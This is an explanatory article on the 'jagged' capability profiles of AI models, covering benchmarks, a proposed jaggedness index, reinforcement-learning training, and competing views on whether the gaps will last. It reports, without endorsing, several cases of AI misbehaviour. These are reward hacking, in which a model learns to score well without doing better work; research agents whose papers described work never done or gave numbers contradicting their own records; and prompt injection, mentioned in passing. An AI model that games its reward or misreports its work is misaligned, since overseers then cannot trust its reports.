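# The uneven ("spiky") capabilities of AI systems and where their social effects fall

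## What an uneven capability profile is and how to measure it

An AI system has an uneven capability profile when its strengths and weaknesses across tasks are very different from those of people. Researchers and journalists also call such a system "spiky" or "jagged". A peak is a task on which the system's performance relative to people is much better than its average, and a gap is a task on which it is much worse.

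The idea of an uneven capability profile matters mostly for general-purpose models, which developers train on broad data so that a single model can draft a contract, debug a program and describe a photograph. The most familiar examples are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People expect a specialised system, built for one kind of task such as driving or predicting the structure of a protein, to do nothing else. But they expect a general-purpose model that can do hard tasks to do easy ones too, because a person who could do the hard tasks almost certainly could.

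### The picture in late 2026

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, and those of late 2026 outperform most experts at much technical work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, before its release on 9 November, Claude Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, and also solved two open problems in black hole physics.

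OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also does very well at a different kind of task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules, and even the goal, by trial and error. ARC Prize, the non-profit laboratory behind the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the model needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. Yet the same model does poorly at reading everyday scenes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (October 2026) tests this with visual questions that people answer by intuition, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. People pass 93.1% of the test, while GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the comparison, passes 53.6% even at its maximum reasoning effort.

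Other failures are lapses in consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the mugs that have no steam rising from them or listing the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The top five models score 96% to 98% on single tries, but their average drops to 85.8% when they have to succeed across repeated tries and across the variants in a family. The best result on this stricter measure is 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Part of the drop would occur even if errors were random, since a model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. But visual perception accounts for 73%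 of the errors, so they are not spread randomly across subjects.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one model in a trial group had got it wrong at least once, so the exam does not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. It shows that gaps still exist in November 2026 and that most of them involve images.

Judgement is the other weak area, and it is harder to score. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had models design new tests of AI, its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results come from Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes a similar result from having Claude Fable 5.2 rebuild a notoriously hard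 literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The scholarship held up under checking, but he found the first version a joyless fifteen-week slog and the next a children's game with bells. The model fixed each fault within minutes after he pointed it out, but identified none of them unprompted. Mollick is not sure whether this reflects a weakness of the model, a difference in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted, and most evidence about judgement is uncertain in the same way.

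### How models learn and how researchers test them

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a single step, in which the model receives a passage with the last word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the model's internal weights to make the word that really came next more probable. A toy example shows how prediction can become skill. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) writes the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order, as a language of 17 symbols. The first sixteen symbols in each sentence record the starting board, and a full stop marks the solution. Each symbol in between names the tile that moves, so a model that learns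 to predict the next symbol is predicting the next move.

Later training stages add particular abilities. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts many tasks and earns a reward whenever an automatic check passes, for instance when its answer matches a known one or its program runs correctly. The method suits mathematics and programming, where an attempt either succeeds or fails. It works less well in creative writing or philosophy, where good and bad are harder to define, as Metz (2026) notes in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*.

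To compare models, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks become less useful as models approach the maximum score. After models passed 90% on a popular test of general knowledge, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) offered Humanity's Last Exam as a replacement, with questions at the edge of what experts know, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Scores can also overstate a model's abilities, since a high score may partly reflect memory of problems seen in training. According to the Yale Review essay, GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, a strong sign that the older problems were in its training data.

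### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

Researchers noticed that machines had uneven capabilities before language models existed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out what became known as Moravec's paradox: machines needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning but far more for low-level perception, which people do without effort. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from Moravec to GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could handle complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. Moravec's paradox would not have led anyone to expect that weakness, because arithmetic was what computers had always done best. The errors on Humanity's First Exam, three quarters of which are visual, look much more like the pattern Moravec described.

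The current image of AI's uneven capabilities dates from 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, after an experiment with consultants, described a "jagged frontier" between the tasks AI could and could not do. The frontier did not follow how hard people found the work. Ethan Mollick was one of several authors, though a VentureBeat article on Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 credits the phrase to him alone. In an interview, Sana Labs' *Ethan Mollick*, he shares the credit with the others and adds that the frontier moves over time.

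In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, used the term "jagged intelligence" to describe how AI systems do some things extremely well by human standards and fail catastrophically at others. He added that "it's not always obvious which is which". In humans, he wrote, many kinds of knowledge and problem-solving improve together from birth to adulthood. His claim is stronger than Dell'Acqua's claim about a jagged frontier, because it concerns how abilities relate to each other as well as where their limits are. Researchers can check it with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding out whether many test scores reflect a few underlying abilities.

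Mollick then coined a third phrase, "Jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence). In April 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, he applied it to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. He described them as superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that it often took an expert to find out where they succeeded and where they failed. In November 2026 he used the same phrase for Claude Fable 5.2, but wrote that the simple errors had mostly gone and the remaining shortfalls were harder to describe.

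The usual examples of what AI cannot do have become outdated, so a claim of this kind is of little use unless it gives a date and names the model. The AI Index for 2026 reported that Google's Gemini Deep Think read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, against about 90% for people, but Google has since replaced that model. Metz wrote in April 2026 that the leading systems could not master any of the ARC-AGI-3 games; by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% in one of the two set-ups that ARC Prize tried.

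### Uneven compared with whom

People's abilities are uneven too. A good mathematician may be unable to draw, and a whole population averages higher on some tasks than on others. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore define unevenness relative to human performance. Their baseline is how a group of people performs on each task, and a model counts as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match the group's. Suppose adults average 90% at telling the time and 5% on a graduate-level chemistry exam. A model with the same two scores has no unevenness under this definition, although the scores are 85 points apart.

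Nobody can measure unevenness from a model alone, because the result depends on which people the model is compared with. Morris and colleagues see two main candidates for the comparison group. Data are easier to get for a representative sample of adults, but a sample of experts makes more sense when the concern is safety or economic effect. The average adult's ability is irrelevant to a question about hacking, for example.

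The measured profile also depends on the tools and software supplied with the model. Morris and colleagues define their measure for a bare model against unaided people, but concede that in practice both have calculators, search engines and other tools. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when the surrounding software carried forward only the notes the model selected. When the software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9%, which almost eliminated the shortfall.

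A capability profile also depends on the list of tasks used to measure it, and Morris and colleagues discuss three ways to draw one up. A list of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, can follow psychologists' established schemes and stay short, at ten to twenty headings. But a model's score on "memory" may predict little about its usefulness, and a scheme designed for humans may leave out skills that people lack. Lists of practical skills are easier to interpret but can be very long. The European Commission's catalogue of occupational skills, for example, has about 14,000 entries. A list weighted by what people use AI for would suit policymakers best, though it would always describe the recent past.

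Measuring an uneven profile requires good human data, which are scarcer than anything else it needs. *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, has a baseline of thirty adult volunteers who each answered 60 questions. The paper states that this sample is meant to check whether the questions make sense, not to estimate a population's ability. That is a reasonable way to validate a test, but the sample is an unreliable basis for a measure that needs both the average and the spread of human scores.

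### The jaggedness index

The measure that Morris and colleagues propose has two steps. The first converts the model's score on each task into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the model stands above or below the human average. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average.) For task *i*, with *x* as the model's score, μ as the human average and σ as the human standard deviation:

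z′ᵢ = max( −C, min( C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ ) )

The outer part of the formula clips the result. With C = 3, the example value Morris and colleagues use, scores above 3 become 3 and scores below −3 become −3. Clipping keeps one vastly superhuman result from outweighing all the others, and it prevents infinite values on tasks that people cannot do at all. The full set of clipped scores is the jaggedness profile.

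The second step boils the profile down to one number, the jaggedness index J, which is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across the N tasks:

J = √( (1/N) · Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² )

Here z̄′ is the average of the clipped scores, and J ranges from 0 to C. J is 0 for any model that is equally far above, or equally far below, people on every task. It therefore does not measure how good the model is, which requires z̄′ as well.

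Morris and colleagues examine two Google models on two benchmarks. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics contest, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles, a predecessor of the games above.

| Model | Task | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
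| Gemini 3 Pro | Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's standardized score in mathematics is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, which would put a person in the top 3% of contestants if contestants' scores followed a normal curve. In visual reasoning, its score is (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02, or roughly the bottom sixth. The average of the two is 0.49, and each score is about 1.50 away from it, so J = 1.50. (With only two tasks, J is always half the distance between the scores.) Gemini 3 Pro has an average of 1.38 and J = 0.91. It is better overall, and its profile is smoother because it gained far more in visual reasoning than in mathematics.

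### Where the index can mislead

Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method, and two tasks cannot establish a trend. The example also calls for caution because its two baselines come from different kinds of people. The mathematics average comes from entrants in a demanding contest, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the visual average comes from people who were not selected in this way. Compared with ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the maximum mathematics score of 3, which would raise J from 1.50 to 2.01.

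The benchmarks also have ceilings. The maximum AIME score is 15, which caps the z-score at 2.50, and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 gives a z-score of only 1.57. Any model that answers everything correctly on both will therefore have J = 0.47, however uneven its abilities are beyond what the two tests measure. Gemini 3 Pro was already close to the maximum in mathematics and had much more room to improve in visual reasoning, so some of its apparent smoothing may come from the ceiling on AIME.

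The choice of tasks can change the index as much as a change in the model can. Suppose a tester gives Gemini 2.5 Pro four mathematics benchmarks and one visual benchmark, and it scores 1.99 on each of the four and −1.02 on the fifth. J falls by 0.30 to 1.20, although the model is the same. That drop is half the improvement attributed to a new generation in the worked example.

Broad headings don't solve the problem either, because models are uneven within them. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 model variants on 155 open scientific questions, asking for as many distinct, coherent ideas as possible on each. The stronger models varied more from question to question than the weak ones, producing many ideas on some and very few on others. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on condensed matter physics and less well on nanoscience, while a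 version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best in neuroscience and was weaker in fundamental physics. These are old models, and a count of ideas is a rough measure of creativity, but the problem is general. A profile with one entry for "science" would average such differences away, and splitting that entry into subfields would change J even though the answers were the same.

Clipping also hides growth in the peaks that most need watching. If a model scores 6 standard deviations above people on one task and 0.47 above them on another, J is about 2.77 without clipping. With C = 3, the 6 becomes a 3 and J is about 1.27. If the peak then rises from 6 to 20, the clipped index does not change. If the weaker task also improves, the clipped index falls, and the model appears smoother even though the gap between its two abilities has grown. Morris and colleagues admit that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary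 and suggest tying it to a human landmark, such as the 99th or 99.9th percentile, which correspond to z-scores of about 2.3 and 3.1. This makes the ceiling easier to interpret, but the index still treats all scores above it as equal, so anyone who wants to follow the peaks of frontier models needs the unclipped scores for each task alongside J.

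## The view that unevenness will last, and how training produces it

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Ethan Mollick both expect AI systems to stay very uneven even as they improve. They attribute this partly to how developers train models and partly to the work people want models to do. The role of training is easier to examine because researchers have published the methods in detail.

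### What the training text covers

Pre-training makes a model good at the things people write about most. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025) that pre-training is appealing because there is an enormous amount of text and developers don't have to decide which parts to use, since they want all of it. A model picks up a wide range of skills at once because people have written down so much of what they do and think, but much more text covers some skills than others. Sutskever suggested that any given mistake might come from thin coverage of a subject, though he added that it is very hard to understand how a model relies on its data.

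A model can also learn a pattern in its training text instead of the skill. The Yale Review essay describes how researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems from a popular mathematics test. In one, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, but every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way. School problems rarely contain a number that the pupil should ignore, so perhaps the models had learned to use every number in the question. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current models get nearly all elementary questions right on a single try.

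*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that AI's abilities are uneven because training lacks a signal for some brain functions. These functions, which include memory of particular events, awareness of one's own thinking, and social reasoning, shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. A finished essay, for instance, seldom shows when its author noticed that an earlier argument was failing. If this explanation is right, more text of the same kind would do little for these abilities. The explanation is still a hypothesis, but the paper does present evidence that current benchmarks lean heavily towards what models have already mastered. If so, test scores understate the gaps.

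### One step of reinforcement learning

Where an automatic check exists, developers can add a great deal of skill after pre-training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model with a method named Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model attempts the same question several times, and the check gives each attempt a reward *r*. The training program then converts each reward into a score, the "advantage", by comparing it with the rest of the group:

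Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and two of them reach the known answer. Those two each earn 1, and the other six earn 0.

1. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25.
2. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. (This version divides by the number of attempts, as *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) sets out.)
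3. Each pass scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73.
4. Each failure scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

The program adjusts the model's weights so that the steps in the two passing attempts become more likely and the steps in the six failures less likely. Over many thousands of questions, the model shifts towards ways of working that pass the check, without anyone having to show it a good solution.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more influence. If only one attempt in eight passes, that attempt scores +2.65. Some researchers consider this a bias and omit the division, according to *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Without the division, the two passes in the example would score +0.75 and the six failures −0.25.

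With or without the division, the model learns nothing from a question when all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, because every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *DAPO* (2025) therefore discards these questions and keeps drawing new ones until every question in the batch has mixed results.

That can take a lot of computing. If each attempt has a probability *p* of passing, *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts needed to get at least one pass and one failure:

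E[N] = 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

On a question it gets right a quarter of the time, the model needs 4.3 attempts on average to produce both a right and a wrong answer. At a success rate of 1% it needs about 100, and at 0.1% about 1,000. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the problem is particularly severe in subjects and styles of reasoning that are new to the model. The two stages of training therefore compound each other. Training on plentiful text gets a model to succeed sometimes, and reinforcement learning can then make it succeed often. Where text is scarce, the model may never produce a first correct answer.

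Long tasks add another difficulty because, as Sutskever told Patel, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before anyone grades its solution, and that single score then has to serve for every step. He expects developers to make more use of value functions, which estimate partway through how well an attempt is going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong before the game ends. He thinks value functions would speed up learning, but that slower methods could eventually reach the same result.

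### Why mathematics and code gain most

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the main fields where answers can be checked automatically. Algebra software or a proof checker can verify mathematics, and unit tests (small programs that run code and check the results) can verify software. The list also includes formal logic, factual questions that a database can settle, and games with a winner.

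Mathematics and code have other advantages besides being easy to check. Both are text, and people have published a great deal of both, so a model starts with some chance of success. Developers can also produce practice material in bulk. Sutskever describes a company that wants a superb competitive programmer, so it collects every contest problem ever set and then generates variations on them. Looking up a fact is just as easy to check, but practice on one fact probably helps a model less with the next fact than practice on one proof helps with the next proof.

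Even in programming, automated tests check only part of the skill. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that a model may write incorrect code that passes weak tests. Code that passes its tests may also be hard for other programmers to maintain. Good design takes judgement, and reinforcement learning on test results does little to develop it.

Beyond these fields, a model's strengths and weaknesses depend heavily on what its developer chooses to train. Sutskever told Patel that, from what he hears, all the companies have teams that build new practice environments, which are tasks with a way to score them. He suspects these teams often take ideas from benchmarks, perhaps without meaning to, because they want the next model's results to look good at release. A model trained this way could excel on the benchmarks but disappoint on similar work outside them.

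Morris and colleagues raise the related possibility that training with verifiable rewards makes models more uneven by pushing them towards specific goals. They did not test it, and in their two-task example the newer Gemini model was less uneven.

### Toner's four sources of unevenness

Toner made the broader case in October 2025 at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley. The transcript, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, identifies four ways tasks differ, and she expects each to keep AI's abilities or usefulness uneven.

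The difference most closely tied to training is how easily someone can check the result. Toner credits reinforcement learning with the rapid progress in mathematics and code, where a good reward signal is available. Business strategy lacks such a signal because its results may take years to appear. She also gives the example of planning a child's summer, in which a parent has to fit together camp dates, friends' plans, reviews and accreditation. None of this is intellectually demanding, but it would be hard to write a program that scored the finished plan.

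Tasks also differ in whether anyone can write down the context they require. A codebase is ideal context because a user can paste it straight into a model. Toner contrasts this with a colleague's job managing research grants at CSET, which involves several awkward university portals and partly outdated guidance documents. The job also depends on knowing whom to ask for an exception and whether that person prefers email or phone. Toner doubts that a system built to handle all this at Georgetown would work elsewhere.

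People try to make AI systems fail in some settings, such as customer service on the open web and military use, but not when a scientist uses AI for her own research. Toner mentioned prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. She thought models were becoming harder to trick, but that some industries would remain much less able than others to tolerate the risk.

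The last of Toner's four sources of unevenness is physical work, which is part of many jobs that look purely mental. An event planner can do most of the job from a computer, but will probably do it worse without walking through the venue or getting to know the suppliers. In science, some physical work is easier to automate than the rest. Robots can already make and measure some new materials, because the work consists of mixing powders or liquids and testing the result. Toner's husband, a chemist, spends much of his time building parts that don't quite work and then rebuilding them.

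Three of the four have little to do with a model's training. They describe the places where people use it, so one model could be very useful to a software company and almost useless to a grants office. Its effects would then be uneven even if it matched people equally well on every benchmark. Rising test scores therefore would not refute Toner's argument, but much of that argument concerns the uneven usefulness of AI and offers little evidence on whether ability itself will stay uneven.

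Toner does not expect progress to be slow, and she says her view is compatible with AI becoming better than people at most or all things in the long run and being very disruptive in the short run. She grants that people who expect automated AI research to fill the gaps may be right. She objects to following a trend to its endpoint and ignoring what happens on the way. She compares the transition to fluid between a hot plate and a cold one, which eventually reaches an even temperature but still has intense hot and cold patches late in the process. Some abilities may be easy to scale up 100,000 times while others remain hard to use at all.

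This makes her claim easier to defend and harder to test. She doesn't specify how long the gaps will last, so a gap that closed after fifteen years would fit her view as well as one that never closed. She disagrees with those who call the gaps temporary mainly about how long the gaps will last and how much can happen before they close.

### Memory and generalisation

Mollick adds a weakness missing from Toner's list, the lack of lasting memory. In *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 post on his newsletter One Useful Thing, he calls it a major source of unevenness. A language model starts each job with the same weights, so it does not permanently learn new tasks or stop repeating mistakes the way a new employee usually does over the first couple of months. Mollick cites scientists who mapped AI's abilities and found rapid improvement in reading, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning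 but very little in memory. He concludes that models could become superhuman in some areas and still be unable to do many things that people can.

Software around the model can make up for part of this. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the software preserved its reasoning between requests. But saved reasoning only lets a model pick up where it left off, without giving it a lasting skill. Mollick says that many companies are working on the problem, but that it may prove harder than they expect. He also notes that mathematics was a well-known weakness until the laboratories concentrated on it.

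Sutskever thinks the problem is more fundamental. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and illustrated this with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever says models are like the first student, but even more so.

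Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for many millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better way of learning than AI systems do. The argument is plausible, but Sutskever does not say what this better way is, and he declined to discuss his ideas about it.

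He does not conclude that the gap is permanent. He takes people's ability to generalise well as proof that a machine could, and he thinks there is probably a way to make one do so. His argument therefore supports lasting unevenness only while developers keep using roughly their present methods.

### A theory based on a fixed training budget

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how training produces uneven abilities. It treats training as a fixed budget of changes to a model's weights, divided among the model's capabilities. Capabilities that do a lot to reduce the model's errors on its training objective receive large shares, and the rest improve slowly. If one capability's share grows, the improvement the theory guarantees for the others falls on average, unless the capabilities draw on the same underlying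 skills.

The theory assumes that capabilities change smoothly as the weights change, that no update makes any of the capabilities under study worse, and that each capability improves roughly in proportion to the share of training it receives. The conclusion that unequal shares produce unequal improvement follows mostly from the third assumption.

Shu and Wei list predictions that could prove them wrong. One is that an early concentration of updates should forecast later unevenness better than model size does. These predictions remain untested, and Shu and Wei acknowledge that the shares depend on how a researcher divides up capabilities. Under their theory, developers could improve a neglected capability by giving it its own training objective, and gaps would last only if developers kept their objectives narrow.

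### The "growing chasm"

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) claim in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They were writing about whether AI can automate AI research. In most tests of this, an agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) has to improve a known number such as a benchmark score, and agents have become very good at that. There is no such number for choosing which question to pursue or recognising that an approach has failed.

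Their evidence comes from an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model usage and further computing credits. The people who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agent's results as conference reviewers would.

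The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors gave the agents' papers overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their usage budget unused. They tested ideas on small or artificial datasets and then presented weak negative results as real findings. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

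This is good evidence that the agents of mid-2026 lacked research judgement, at least on two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, but bias is unlikely to explain marks this low. Kapoor and Narayanan, who claim that the chasm exists, worked on the study, as did Toner. The study measured the agents at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the gap is growing, and stronger models have come out since.

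Other results from late 2026 suggest that an automatic check is not enough either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked frontier models to discover a training technique as good as a recent human-developed one that the models had never seen. Anyone can measure how much such a technique helps, yet the models' best attempts achieved at most 15% of the gain from the human technique, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI's figures for its own agents are mixed. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

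Whether a task is checkable or open-ended therefore explains only part of the pattern. A task can have a good check and still require an idea so unlikely that almost every attempt fails. The worked example showed why reinforcement learning would be slow to help with such tasks.

### Rewards for work without an exact answer

Developers have long used human preferences as a source of rewards. If models could learn only from exact checks, the case for lasting gaps would be very strong. According to The Yale Review essay, companies employ thousands of people to choose the best of several responses from a model, and use their choices for further training. Developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. It can then score any number of new answers, including answers to questions with no correct solution. *Writing-Zero* (2025) uses a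 similar approach to try to extend the methods of verifiable rewards to writing.

A model trained with a reward model may learn to score well without doing better work, a problem known as reward hacking. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's finding that a reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale reinforcement learning. For this reason, DeepSeek used simple rules for accuracy and format instead in the first stage of its reasoning work, which kept the training on questions with definite answers.

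A rubric is a possible middle way. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a test in which scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished research direction and a rubric listing the conditions any good paper on it must meet. Nine frontier agents each wrote fifteen papers, and none of the 135 met all the conditions.

Welleck used the rubrics to test agents, but they could also serve as rewards, and the worked example shows why partial credit would matter. If only a perfect paper earned a reward, all 135 papers would earn 0 and the agents would learn nothing. Suppose instead that the reward is the number of conditions met, and that eight attempts meet 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 7 out of ten. The average is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.41. Measured in standard deviations from the average, the best attempt scores +2.12 and the worst −1.41, so the model can learn from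 the differences between attempts even though none met all ten conditions.

In the same experiment, 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. A grader who saw only the finished paper might have rewarded some of these false claims, so a useful reward for research would also have to draw on the records, which makes grading slower and more expensive.

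Models may be better at judging research than their performance as researchers suggests. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, and in dozens of rounds the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers also raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on. So the models could recognise poor research before they could produce good research, and a developer could try to use their judgements as a training reward. DeepSeek's experience is a reason to doubt that such graders would stay reliable once a model had trained against them millions of times.

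### Whether gains carry over to other tasks

Gaps could also close without any new kind of reward if practice on checkable tasks improved performance on everything else. Such practice clearly helps with similar tasks. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then tested it on standard mathematics benchmarks that were not in its training data. On one set of 500 problems, its accuracy rose from 13% to 55% after it imitated worked solutions, and to 65% after reinforcement learning. Much of the first gain came from learning to present answers in the required format, and the paper attributes the real transfer to the reinforcement stage.

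Training in one subject can improve another without the reverse being true. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models in one field and calculated the minimum accuracy that theory could guarantee in another. Training on mathematics raised this minimum in every other field, by as much as 25.9 percentage points for general reasoning. Training in other fields left the minimum for mathematics unchanged or slightly lower, with a drop of 4 points after training on database queries. Database queries were the most isolated skill, since no training in another field guaranteed even 13% accuracy on them. Actual accuracy may be higher than these minimums. The results count against the idea that training with verifiable rewards improves only the skill being trained, but they cover only fields whose answers a program can check.

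*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) provides a more direct test by comparing checkable work with open conversation. It trained several models with the same learning algorithm and the same number of questions, varying only the kind of question and the source of the reward. Training with automatic checks improved reasoning, but its benefits for conversation levelled off far below those from training with a reward model. Training on open-ended questions with a reward model greatly improved conversation and produced large gains in reasoning and coding.

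This supports Toner's view that ease of checking matters, because models trained only on what a program can check fell behind on other tasks. It also weakens the prediction that the resulting gaps will last, since a form of training that developers already use fixed them. However, conversation is fairly easy to check, because a reader can judge a reply within seconds, whereas nobody can judge a business strategy until years after the model proposes it.

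## The view that the gaps are temporary

In the newsletter post *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (Philosophical Multicore, August 2026), Michael Dickens argues that people misread the trend in AI by expecting models to get better at what they already do well, such as coding, but never to learn strategic planning or physical work. Most of the impressive abilities of current models are in fields where AI was nearly useless five years ago. The simplest extrapolation is that AI will keep gaining new skills, so anyone who expects the present gaps to last is predicting a break with recent history. Dickens makes no strong prediction about whether the new skills will come, or in what order.

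### Gaps that have closed

Four former weaknesses show how fast a gap can close.

- Arithmetic and school mathematics: GPT-2, a 2019 model, could barely count to five. In 2021 the best models solved about 5% of MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and its creators thought that doing much better would take new algorithms. Scores reached 50% by mid-2022 and passed 90% by 2024, according to Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In July 2026 several AI systems earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Ajeya Cotra of METR notes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).
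- Working code: GPT-4 on its own solved about 2% of SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. By April 2026 the best model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person three hours, according to the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.
- Research mathematics: Models solved about 2% of FrontierMath when Epoch AI, a research group, released it in November 2024. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest problems to "resist AIs for several years at least", as *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* reports. The top score was 94% by September 2026.
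- Visual puzzles: Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 41% to 75%, passing the human average, in the comparison by Morris and colleagues.

A weakness can also be closer to disappearing than it looks. Todd says he was slow to appreciate that, on a logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Models that score 2% on a benchmark may therefore seem stuck while they are improving steadily, and then beat the benchmark within two years, as happened with FrontierMath.

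But Dickens starts with what AI does well today and looks back, a method that can only find gaps that have closed. A fairer test would take a list of weaknesses written in advance and count how many have been fixed. Aschenbrenner made such a list in 2024, writing that models had no long-term memory, couldn't use a computer, answered without thinking first, could handle only short exchanges and knew nothing about the user's company.

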